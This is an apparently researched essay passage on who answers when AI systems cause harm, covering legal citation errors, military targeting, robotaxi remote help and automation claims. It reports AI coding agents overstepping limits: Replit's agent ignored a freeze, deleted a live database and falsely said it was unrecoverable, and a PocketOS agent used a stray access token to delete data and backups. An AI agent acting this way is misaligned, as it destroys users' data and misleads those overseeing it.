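Courts have been harsher when lawyers had no real checking procedure or were slow to admit what had happened. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, sanctioned two immigration lawyers for invented cases and for a lack of candour. *9th Circ. Suspends 2 Attys For 6 Months Over AI Hallucinations* (Varona, 2026) reports that they had not checked citations from unlicensed brief writers. The court ordered each lawyer to pay $2,500 and suspended both from practising before it for six months. The judges wrote that they might have been more lenient if the lawyers had disclosed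 the use of AI and apologised when they first tried to correct the briefs.

Judges can also consider a lack of time. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware decision in which the judge fined only two of the three lawyers who had broken professional rules. The third, a local lawyer, had received the brief at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway.

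### Replit and the deleted database

A lawyer can read an AI's output before filing it, but a programmer who uses an AI agent may not be able to review its actions beforehand, because the agent can change a live system directly.

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, whose product lets people build software by describing what they want. He had ordered a freeze on all changes, but on the ninth day of the trial he found that the agent had deleted his company's live database. The agent wrongly reported that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it himself.

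Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it "should never be possible", NDTV reports. He did not blame the customer, Lemkin, and offered him a refund. Replit began automatically separating customers' test databases from their live ones, improved its recovery tools and worked on a mode in which the agent can only plan.

Lemkin could have been more careful, since he continued the experiment after complaining of "rogue changes" and invented data, according to Tom's Hardware. But he had told the agent to stop making changes, and nobody approved the deletion. His freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, which the agent could fail to follow. Replit could make such a deletion technically impossible for an agent working on a test version, and it later made changes aimed at doing so.

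A later accident shows that a user may not know what an agent can access. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes how, in April 2026, an agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that serves car-rental businesses. The company's founder, Jeremy Crane, had given the agent a routine task in a test environment. When the agent's login details did not work, it used an access token (a password for programs) that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had not meant to give the agent that access, but someone had left the token where the agent could find it.

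### Amazon and Kiro

Amazon explained a similar failure very differently. In mid-December 2025, a tool that customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud-computing business, use to track their spending stopped working for 13 hours in parts of mainland China. Rosner-Uddin (2026) reported in the *Financial Times* article *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and that it had set out to "delete and recreate the environment".

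Amazon called this "user error, not AI error". It publicly attributed the problem to a "misconfigured role", meaning that the engineer had broader access than the company intended. Amazon says that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem, and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

Several employees, however, told the newspaper that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the people using them, with the same permissions, and that the engineers had not needed the usual approval from a second person. A senior employee said the engineers had let the agent resolve the problem "without intervention", so apparently nobody reviewed the deletion. The employee called this outage and an earlier one "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon also wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking how many did.

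Both accounts can be true. The engineer's permissions explain why the deletion was possible, but not why the agent deleted a live system. Even if the cause was user error, as Amazon says, much of the responsibility would stay with Amazon because it was both vendor and deployer. It built the agent, employed its user and controlled the user's access.

Afterwards, Amazon made a second person's review mandatory for access to live systems and gave staff more training. The company said it did this to learn from the event, not because the event was serious. Improving a system after an accident does not prove that the company had been negligent, and American courts generally refuse to treat later repairs as proof of negligence, partly so that companies are not afraid to make them. But the change shows that Amazon could have required the second review earlier. An approval request to the same engineer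 might have helped less, since most of the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command.

A similar argument followed outages of Amazon's shopping site in March 2026. According to OSnews, which quotes the *Financial Times*, an internal note said the contributing factors included uses of generative AI whose safeguards were "not yet fully established". The note had also mentioned "Gen-AI assisted changes", but someone removed that reference before a meeting, Fortune (2026) reports, citing CNBC. Amazon again blamed user error in a public statement and said that only one of the incidents had involved AI tools. But it added that "our systems allowed" the error to have a broader impact than it should have, which makes the company's systems part of the cause.

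*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) argues that such a deletion always depends on human decisions about the agent's permissions, training and deployment. Calling the agent autonomous can hide these decisions. Describing the Amazon deletion as user error could also hide them, by drawing attention to one engineer.

### Explaining a decision that someone else made

Some workers have to defend AI decisions they did not make or approve. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management, mostly about the AI systems they used every day. They group these systems into three roles.

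An "assistant" system advises a worker who makes the decision, such as software that marks scans for a radiologist. An "arbiter" makes the decision, and the worker has to explain it. A "manager" assigns work or makes recommendations that staff are expected to follow. A recruiting director who used a "manager" system said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending".

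The loan staff worked with arbiters, software that approved or refused applications, and customers then asked the staff why. "I'm the person sitting in front of the customer," one banker said. A loan officer described two friends in very similar situations and could not explain why only one got a loan. Two branch managers said that the software could miss the circumstances of a bankruptcy, such as a natural disaster, and that they had few ways to correct it.

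Lee and colleagues call such a worker an "explainer-of-record" and the underlying problem an "accountability-authority asymmetry", meaning that the worker must answer for a decision the system had the authority to make. The benefits clerk has some of this problem even though she can block a refusal. If her manager questions her every time she disagrees with the software, it works like the recruiting director's software, regardless of her job description.

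The study is small, and the researchers chose the three fields because they expected them to differ. All the arbiters were in finance, so the problem may be partly due to how banks work. The researchers also interviewed only workers, not their employers or customers. SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026) describes a larger field study of banking, recruitment and biotechnology, which found that employers also expected workers to defend AI decisions they had not made.

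The problem can grow when several programs work in sequence. According to SmarterArticles, a 2026 paper in the journal *Digital Society* calls this a "responsibility cascade", in which moral responsibility diminishes from one step to the next. Suppose one program reads a claimant's bank records, a second classifies the payments and a third drafts the refusal. A clerk who sees only the draft can't tell that the first program misread a date. This is a version of the problem of many hands in which software carries out some of the steps. The paper is conceptual and does not measure how often this happens. The engineers who connected the programs are also still responsible for that choice, however many steps follow.

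### When is it fair to blame the individual?

The cases differ most in what the person could have done before the harm.

| | Control | Knowledge | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer who signs a brief | Chooses what to file | Knows that AI invents cases | Usually enough to look them up | Can remove any citation |
| Replit's customer | Could give instructions but not enforce them | Had seen earlier unauthorised changes | None, because the agent did not ask | Could stop using the product |
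| Amazon's engineer | Let the agent act | May not have known how much access it had | Unclear | Could probably have asked for a second review |
| Loan officer | Very little | Does not know the reasons | More time would not help | Cannot change the decision |

The lawyer is the easiest to blame, because she passes all four tests. She also risks little by rejecting the AI's output. Mock jurors often penalise a doctor for overruling an AI, but no judge would fault a lawyer for leaving out a case she could not find. If her firm gives her an hour to write a brief that needs a day, the partner who set the deadline deserves some of the blame, though the lawyer could still refuse to sign the brief.

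The loan officer would not deserve blame for a refusal, but he would for making up a reason for it. The engineer is harder to judge because his blame depends on what he knew, which Amazon has not said publicly. If he let Kiro run unattended knowing that it could delete a live system, he was careless. But if Amazon had given him the access to do that by mistake, he might reasonably have expected to be stopped.

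Even when one person deserves blame, others may share it. A lawyer may deserve her fine even if the vendor oversold its AI research tool. But the fine doesn't compensate anyone for the tool's faults, and the vendor has little reason to fix them if its customers are always the ones penalized.

### Should every AI system have a named owner?

One proposal is to name an accountable person before anything goes wrong. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group published the views of 29 experts on the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." SmarterArticles reports that 72% agreed, 17% disagreed and the rest were neutral. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman described his fear: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Tshilidzi Marwala of the United Nations University strongly disagreed with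 the statement, arguing that such governance does not necessarily fail.

Agreeing with the statement does not settle which human should be held responsible, and the article's recommendations differ on this. One is to "name a human accountable for every decision", because regulators and courts need someone to hold responsible. Another is to share responsibility among the developers, the company that deploys the agent and the people who decided what it would be used for.

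Naming an owner gives victims and regulators someone to ask, and it also makes it one person's job to find out what the agent can access. At PocketOS, an owner with that duty might have searched for stray access tokens before the agent found one.

The objection is that a company can name a responsible person who has no power. SmarterArticles warns that the blame may land on an employee who did not design the system, can't fully inspect it and could do little to stop it. Walton, in *The decision no one authored*, adds that identifying the person is not enough, even when everyone agrees who it is. In his example, a firm can identify the recruiter behind a decision, but she did none of the evaluation that would make it hers, so holding her responsible amounts to finding someone to blame.

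This is a strong objection to naming a person for every decision, since an agent may make thousands a day and nobody could evaluate them all. It is a weaker objection to naming one owner for each system. The owner has to decide what the system may do, what it may access and whether it should keep running, but she doesn't have to judge every loan or line of code. One person can do that if she has the authority.

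Webb's position as managing partner came close to this. He could decide how his firm checked its filings, so it was reasonable to make him answer for a failure to check. An engineer at Amazon who became Kiro's "owner" would have a much weaker position if executives still set the target for how many developers used AI. Even a senior owner may depend on a vendor that changes the software without telling her, so naming her should not release the vendor from responsibility. If she needs someone else's permission to switch the system off, the company should probably name that person instead.

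## Who is answerable for a military strike planned with AI?

Nine months after missiles destroyed an elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, the United States had neither accepted responsibility nor published its investigation. Yet every strike has a commander, so an army ought to find it easier than a company to name someone who answers for an AI system.

### The strike and the official response

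The missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh school on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, while parents were on their way to collect their children. Weapons experts identified fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that Israel is not known to have.

Estimates of the number of dead range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. In April, a local Iranian prosecutor revised an earlier count of 168 down to 156. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that Iranian officials put the toll at 175 or more. Iranian state media gave the highest figure, 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence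 tied to strike*. The total of 182 may be a mistake, because other reports gave 168 as the number of children and adults together.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. In July he told Fox News "it is possible" that old intelligence or an American mistake had led to the strike, but he doubted there could be a conclusive report. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, which runs the war, told Congress in May that the incident "correlated with a US strike", but would not say that the United States was responsible. Unnamed officials had already told The New York Times in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault.

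An officer from outside Central Command then led a fuller investigation. In April he submitted his findings to Central Command, whose own officers had set the missile's coordinates. An American official told Cohen that the command needed more time because the failures went back years. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials meant to hold the report back until after November's elections, according to DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026). Five days later, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the investigation was continuing, according to RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026). The elections have passed, and the report has not been released.

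### How the school stayed on the target list

Satellite images of the site are public, but almost everything known about what happened inside the military comes from unnamed officials or press accounts of the unreleased review.

The school building used to belong to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The images show that a fence separated it from the base by 2016, and that it later had its own entrances, a sports field and brightly painted walls. The school also had a website.

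The Defense Intelligence Agency, which keeps records of possible targets, still listed the building as a military site. People briefed on the preliminary inquiry told The New York Times that the agency passed this entry to Central Command, whose officers used it to set the coordinates.

One analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a digital tool with no link to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a *Los Angeles Times* report on the investigation. That database dates from the 1980s, depends heavily on manual entry, and should have been replaced years ago. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry. An American official gave the Associated Press a similar account in a July article archived by Airwars, and said the people who prepared targets did not know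 the building was a school. In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked Hegseth why the school had stayed on the list for years after the analyst's warning (Kaine, 2026).

Commanders may have had a less specific warning too. Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed alerts about badly outdated intelligence on Iranian targets for the sake of "expediency" and approved strikes, including the one on the school. The alerts appeared in the software staff use to prepare targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). As these sources describe them, the alerts concerned the age of the information and did not identify any building as a school.

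Several people should also have looked at the target before the launch. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual practice for a fixed target. Military lawyers can examine the target list, and reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders can also order target vetting, which tests the intelligence behind a target, but The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone ordered it here. No public account names the officer who approved the strike or describes what that officer saw.

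The Pentagon had recently cut the staff whose job was to prevent such mistakes. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026) that it had hired about 166 people from 2022 to reduce civilian harm, then eliminated their positions under Hegseth. Wes Bryant, who worked in the main office, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on the "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. A former Pentagon official called the bombing a natural result of the cuts. That is hard to establish, because the list was already out of date when Bryant worked there and nobody has shown that his colleagues would have reached Minab's entry before the war.

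### What the Maven software did

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images, radar and other intelligence in one program. Staff can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can also suggest targets, rank them and help match them to weapons. Language models inside it, such as Anthropic's Claude, search and summarise documents.

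Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that senior officials have said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify priority targets in Iran. The officials have not said whether Maven played any part in the Minab strike. Central Command declined to comment when The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) asked about this.

Accounts of the language models' role in targeting conflict. The Decoder reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites reports that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 targets that American forces struck within 96 hours. But The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets and only helps officers find points of interest. Some of the disagreement may be about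 what counts as creating a target. None of these accounts says that a model picked out the school.

### Humans, AI or the institution?

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who compiled and checked the target lists. Their view fits the evidence that the false entry was older than any of the language models. The officials who spoke to The New York Times also thought new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti adds that AI might have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new images, or even searching the internet, would have revealed the school.

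But "humans" here covers thousands of people, including an analyst who got it right in 2019. Calling the strike a human error puts that analyst in the same category as the commanders who reportedly bypassed the alerts. Albergotti wrote in March that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target. If CNN's later report about the alerts is correct, at least some of the people responsible did have reason to doubt it.

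Bloomberg's September account of the unreleased review gives AI a larger part. According to Chennamkulath's (2026) summary in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, investigators found outdated intelligence, a wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Woodcock and Dorsey suggest these problems could combine to cause harm even if AI did not create the false entry, because AI can turn an outdated record into a strike faster than people can question the record.

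That is plausible, but it needs evidence about this target. The building had been on file for years, so there was plenty of time to check it. To show that reliance on AI made the difference, investigators would have to find, for example, that Maven moved the school up the list or that reviewers skipped a check because they assumed the software had done it. Chennamkulath's summary lists reliance on AI as one link in a chain, which is a weaker claim than the headlines that the Pentagon had blamed AI.

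Crootof argues that the Pentagon is to blame for a "deeply flawed decision-making process", whether or not AI was part of it. Her explanation accounts for more of the reported facts than the other two, because an institution decides whether its databases share information, whether vetting is optional, and whether a commander can dismiss an alert. Woodcock and Dorsey describe testimony in a Sky documentary from a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, who said the agency's rules required staff to revalidate targets every three to five years. The analyst said that colleagues repeatedly warned senior staff that they were far behind, and that the leadership accepted the delay.

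She is less convincing when she blames recent policy. The analyst's note went missing in 2019, and the civilian-harm programme that began in 2022 did not correct the entry either. Blaming the institution also shouldn't excuse individuals inside it. If particular commanders bypassed the alerts to have targets ready sooner, that was their own choice and not a result of the old database.

### Why "humans decide" does not settle it

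Cooper has assured the public that humans make the final decision about what to strike. In the same remarks, Cooper said that AI tools can turn work that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Both statements can be true, but the second makes the first less meaningful. An officer who approves a strike on a building labelled as a naval facility is in much the same position as the benefits clerk reading "income above limit". The officer has the authority to refuse but may have been given no reason to do so. Automation bias could make this worse, although no published evidence shows that it affected this approval.

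The time available depends on the number of targets and of reviewers. Woodcock and Dorsey report that the Pentagon hopes eventually to generate up to 1,000 targets an hour. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 100 reviewers are on duty at any moment and each target needs only one of them:

| Pace | One target every | Time per reviewer for each target |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 targets in 96 hours | 69 seconds | 1 hour 55 minutes |
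| 1,000 targets an hour | 3.6 seconds | 6 minutes |

A reviewer could compare old and new satellite images at the first pace, but at the second, the same staff would have little time to do more than read the label, even though the assurance that a human decides would still be true.

Unlike the benefits clerk, who could not change her quota, a senior commander can postpone a strike, order vetting, or leave out every target whose record is too old. If humans really did decide, as the public was assured, commanders with those powers have more to explain than the last reviewer to look at the image.

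### Why the law may hold nobody liable

International humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The lawyer Bill Boothby writes that the strike appears to have broken the rules against attacking civilians and civilian buildings (Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*). But he says it was a war crime only if someone intentionally directed it at such targets with the required knowledge. An officer who sincerely believed the building was a naval facility would lack that intent.

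Others think recklessness could be enough for a war crime. An article in Lawfare argues that sufficiently reckless individuals may be guilty of one. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* accepts that failing to take precautions is not a war crime in itself, but treats a gross failure as evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. It considers the failure at Minab so obvious that the people who prepared the target could hardly deny accepting the risk.

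This conclusion seems premature given what has been reported so far. The analyst knew about the school but did not order the strike. The commanders reportedly knew that the data was old but may not have known that this building had changed. In a hypothetical case, a commander approves 1,000 targets using old records, and each has a 0.1% chance of having become a civilian site. The chance of hitting at least one civilian site is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, but a prosecutor would normally have to prove the commander's state of mind about one particular strike, where the risk looked negligible.

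A United Nations fact-finding mission, which began investigating the strike in March, has concluded that the United States committed war crimes in Iran. *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (Rona, 2026) argues that the mission could have made a more convincing case. The mission cannot convict anyone, and the United States does not accept the International Criminal Court's authority over its forces, so any prosecution would probably depend on the American military.

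A country can break the law even if none of its soldiers is a criminal. Several writers for Just Security, a website on law and security, have discussed the U.S. strike on an elementary school in Minab in these terms. Joseph Orenstein, in Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, rejects the idea that the strike was a simple accident. He argues that approving a strike on a fixed site without current, verified intelligence is itself a violation (quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited*, 2026). Amann and Dannenbaum (2026) ask in *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* whether the strike broke humanitarian law, and discuss American accountability in *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II*. Trumbull (2026), in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, warns that this law is badly suited to giving the public quick answers after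 civilians die.

If Orenstein is right, the United States owes reparation. But the right to claim it would usually belong to Iran's government, and Crootof points out that nothing guarantees the families a share.

The vendors are even harder to hold liable. Crootof writes that military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects. Under a 1988 Supreme Court decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a contractor is generally not liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers it knew about. Even without this protection, Palantir could argue that the false label came from the Pentagon's own database.

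### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes, an American warship in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system collected radar data and displayed nearby aircraft. Crootof writes that Aegis wrongly marked the airliner as a fighter jet and that the crew, in a case of automation bias, believed this despite contradictory data.

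The Navy's investigation put more of the blame on the crew. A sailor had linked the airliner to a military identification signal, which probably came from another aircraft. Aegis correctly recorded that the airliner was climbing, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them. The investigators thought stress and the expectation of an attack had distorted how the crew read the data. They also criticised the design of the large screens the captain relied on, which did not show altitude.

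Defence Secretary Frank Carlucci decided not to discipline anyone. The investigation led to recommendations to make altitude easier to see, and in 1990 the Navy started a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Its researchers tested clearer displays and developed training for crew members to practise sharing information and correcting one another's mistakes. These changes treated the crew and the screens as a single system. But they were meant for people with minutes to identify an approaching aircraft, and would not have corrected an old entry in a target database.

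Relatives of some of the dead sued the United States and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case. American law bars claims against the government over combat in wartime, and the court held that the companies were protected too, so it did not have to decide whether Aegis was defective.

Iran also took the United States to the International Court of Justice. The two countries settled in 1996, eight years after the attack. Under the settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the 248 Iranians who had died, about $250,000 for each victim, without admitting legal liability.

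### Paying for accidents

Crootof has long argued for a more reliable way to compensate civilians. She agrees that nobody should be convicted of a war crime for an act that was not wilful. But she says this leaves a loophole, because neither international nor American law provides a remedy for accidental harm. She proposes mechanisms to pay victims and formally recognise what happened to them, which would also give armies a reason to prevent accidents.

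Such a scheme would suit the Minab case, because families would not have to prove whether the database, Maven or a commander was the main cause. It could also pay them if there was a responsibility gap.

The effect of compensation on the military's behaviour is less certain. At the 1996 rate, payments for the 157 people whom Airwars identified would cost about $39 million, or roughly twice that after inflation. Even the higher amount is about 0.01% of an annual defence budget of more than $800 billion. Payments might still matter if each one required a public explanation, or if the money came from the budget of the command that ordered the strike.

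The scheme would also need someone other than the military to establish who carried out an attack. If families could claim only after the United States had accepted responsibility, those in Minab would still be unable to claim.

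## How does the public respond when a claimed safeguard proves misleading?

After the Minab strike, the American public heard that humans make the final decision about targets, and had no way to check. People usually have to take an organisation's word for how it supervises its systems. That word can mislead them in three ways:

- A company can hide human work behind a claim of automation, for example by saying that software places its customers' orders when call-centre workers type them in.
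- It can hide automation behind a claim of human review, as UnitedHealth's members accuse it of doing.
- It can describe a real check as stronger than it is. The benefits office does this if it tells the woman who lost her flat that a clerk "reviewed" her claim.

Hidden workers make a machine look more capable than it is, so people may rely on it too much. The other two make a decision look more careful than it was, so people may not bother to appeal.

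### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo had publicly described its remote assistants in a May 2024 blog post, which compared asking them for help to "phone-a-friend" (quoted in Tangermann, 2026). But it had published little about how many there were, where they worked or how often the cars needed them. On 3 February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, wrote to Waymo and six other companies to ask for these details. He noted in the letters that only Florida required remote operators to be in the United States (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

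The next day, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, appeared before a Senate committee. Markey asked whether any of the assistants worked abroad. Peña replied that some were in the Philippines but could not say how many, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo’s Fully Autonomous Vehicles Have Fleet Response Agents in the Philippines*. He also told the senators, "They provide guidance. They do not remotely drive the vehicles."

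Many people heard only the first part. The news site Futurism published Tangermann's article under a headline preserved in Briefly's *It Turns Out Waymos Are Being Controlled by Workers in the Philippines*. Sims (2026), on the technology site TechSpot, went further with the title *Waymo Admits That Its Autopilot Is Often Just Guys from the Philippines*, although Peña had not admitted this.

Some journalists corrected the story quickly. Futurism softened its headline, and SFist (2026), a San Francisco news site, added a note saying the cars stay in control. A writer at The Verge who had watched the whole hearing published a rebuttal, which techyes copied in *No, remote operators in the Philippines are not ‘controlling’ Waymo robotaxis* (2026).

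Waymo did not publish figures until 17 February. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Waymo added in a letter to Markey that about half of its assistants were in the Philippines. It also wrote that its assistants usually answer within seconds, and that the car resolves most of its questions itself before anyone replies. Markey's office released the letter in the same file as Interiano's (2026) *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*.

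If each assistant helps one car at a time, 70 people can help at most 2.3% of 3,000 cars at once, so the viral claim that they are driving the fleet can't be true.

Waymo's published figures don't show how much its cars depend on people, though, because they fit very different rates of requests for help. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week. If each request takes 30 seconds (an invented figure), they could answer 1.4 million a week, or one for every three miles that Waymo's cars drive. If they are busy only a tenth of the time, they answer one for every 28 miles.

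Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years, thinks the denial was narrower than it sounded. He argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that a car can be "in charge" while a person does part of the driving, for example by telling it the colour of a traffic light. He wanted Waymo to state in writing that its assistants are not drivers. Waymo came close in its letter, writing that they "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle".

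The letter also describes one exception, in which specially trained staff in the United States can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 mph. Waymo says they have never done this outside training.

Waymo had told the public too little, and many people then came to believe something false. The false belief spread more easily because nobody outside the company had a number to rebut it with.

### What Markey's investigation found

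*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by Senator Edward J. Markey's office on 31 March 2026, reports that all seven companies refused to say how often people help their cars. Waymo called the number of requests for help "not material" to how well its system performs. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, wrote that such figures could mislead because companies measure them differently.

This argument has some merit, since frequent requests for help may just reflect caution, and Waymo says its cars sometimes request help even when they could proceed confidently. But Markey had also asked how often a person's answer changes the car's plan. That number would be much harder to dismiss, and the companies did not give it either.

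The report also criticises delays in the connection between car and assistant. Typical one-way delays ranged from about 100 milliseconds at May Mobility to 300 at Motional. Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. At Waymo, the delay was 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. At 30 mph, a car travels about four feet in that extra tenth of a second.

An extra tenth of a second of delay would matter a great deal to someone steering from Manila. The report cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but according to the report, nobody has worked out what delay is dangerous for remote advice. A remote assistant takes seconds to read and answer a question, so the extra tenth of a second probably matters little as long as the car keeps monitoring the road.

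The finding about driving licences is more serious. Waymo's assistants in the Philippines need a local licence, not an American one, although Waymo says it trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. But moving every assistant to the United States would not have prevented the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* notes that the assistant who gave it was in Michigan.

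At the February hearing, a Tesla vice-president told senators that nobody could reach the driving controls from outside the vehicle. That is hard to reconcile with Tesla's later answer to Markey that its remote staff can take control of a car and drive it at up to 10 mph. Yet the viral posts were about Waymo, which had said that its assistants do not drive. Waymo had been vague, but the claim that angered people, that remote staff drive the cars, was closer to the truth at Tesla.

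Some of the suspicion fell on the assistants. Markey told the hearing that "we don't know if these people have US driver's licenses" and warned in a statement that hostile actors could take over centres abroad. The assistants did not choose where Waymo put its offices or what it told the public.

### When the customer does the hidden work

The names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving" also hide human work, but here Tesla's customers do it, by supervising the car.

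The name of a driver-assistance system can change what people think is safe. In 2019, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research group funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers on the names of five systems without telling them who made each one. 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33% for each of the other names. The drivers judged only the names, so the survey doesn't show how many would have let go in a car.

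California's Department of Motor Vehicles accused Tesla of misleading advertising in 2022. In December 2025, the department adopted a judge's finding that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading. The judge had recommended suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days, but the department gave Tesla time to fix its marketing first.

Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the name Full Self-Driving in 2024. In January 2026, it stopped offering Autopilot on new cars in the United States and Canada. In February, the department announced that Tesla had done enough to avoid the suspension, so it lost no days of sales. New customers who wanted the car to steer itself now had to subscribe to the system still called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)".

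The ruling did not get existing customers any money back, and some are suing for it. In August 2025, Judge Rita Lin allowed certain Californian buyers to sue Tesla as a group over its claims about self-driving.

### How Cruise lost its permit

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, lost far more than Tesla did, and within weeks. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

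Cruise told journalists about the first part and left out the dragging. The Department of Motor Vehicles said that Cruise's staff had also shown it a video that ended when the car first stopped, which Cruise disputed. Lawyers hired by Cruise to investigate the matter later concluded that staff had tried to play officials the full video over a poor internet connection and had not mentioned the dragging aloud.

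On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise stopped driverless rides across the country two days later. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned in November, and the company dismissed nine other senior people in December.

The fines were small by comparison. Cruise paid $112,500 to a state regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road-safety agency and $500,000 to settle a criminal case in which it admitted filing a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024. GM cited cost and competition, so the scandal was probably only one reason.

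Cruise's leaders faced consequences, which is unusual when an AI system with a human in the loop fails. A regulator could stop the cars without proving who had caused the woman's injuries, because Cruise needed its permission to operate. The regulator also knew what Cruise had shown it, so it could decide it had been misled without relying on the company's records.

The scandal also led Cruise to disclose how often its cars received remote help, the kind of figure that Markey could not get. After The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff had to intervene every two and a half to five miles, Vogt wrote that the cars received remote help 2–4% of the time.

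### Human labour sold as AI

Other companies have exaggerated what their software could do when no one's safety depended on it.

| Product | The claim | The people behind it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nate, a shopping app | AI completes purchases in online shops | Contractors, many in the Philippines, placed the orders by hand, according to prosecutors | In April 2025, prosecutors charged the founder with defrauding investors of more than $40 million |
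| Presto Voice, a system for drive-through restaurants | AI takes orders without human staff | Remote workers helped with most orders | In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, found that Presto had misled investors, but did not fine it |
| Amazon's Just Walk Out | Cameras and sensors work out what shoppers take | About 1,000 workers in India labelled videos and checked sales | Online ridicule, but no penalty |

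The Amazon case is the least clear. The news site The Information reported that workers had reviewed 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022. Amazon disputed this and said the workers mostly labelled data to improve the system and checked only a small minority of visits. Amazon removed the system from most of its larger American grocery stores in 2024, saying customers wanted to see what they were spending as they shopped.

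In the Nate and Presto cases, the authorities acted on behalf of investors, who had paid for technology that did not work as described. Customers mostly got what they had ordered. A patient or passenger who relies on an exaggerated safeguard may lose much more than an investor, but has a harder time proving that the false claim caused the loss.

### Does trust recover?

Experiments suggest that people forgive bad behaviour more easily than deception. In *Promises and Lies* (2006), Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow had people play a game in which they could entrust money to a partner, who at first kept it. Trust recovered after the partner behaved well for several rounds, but it never fully recovered if the partner had also lied, even after a promise and an apology. This may not hold for companies, because the partners were individuals playing for small sums, while a company can replace its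 chief executive and its customers may not remember what it said.

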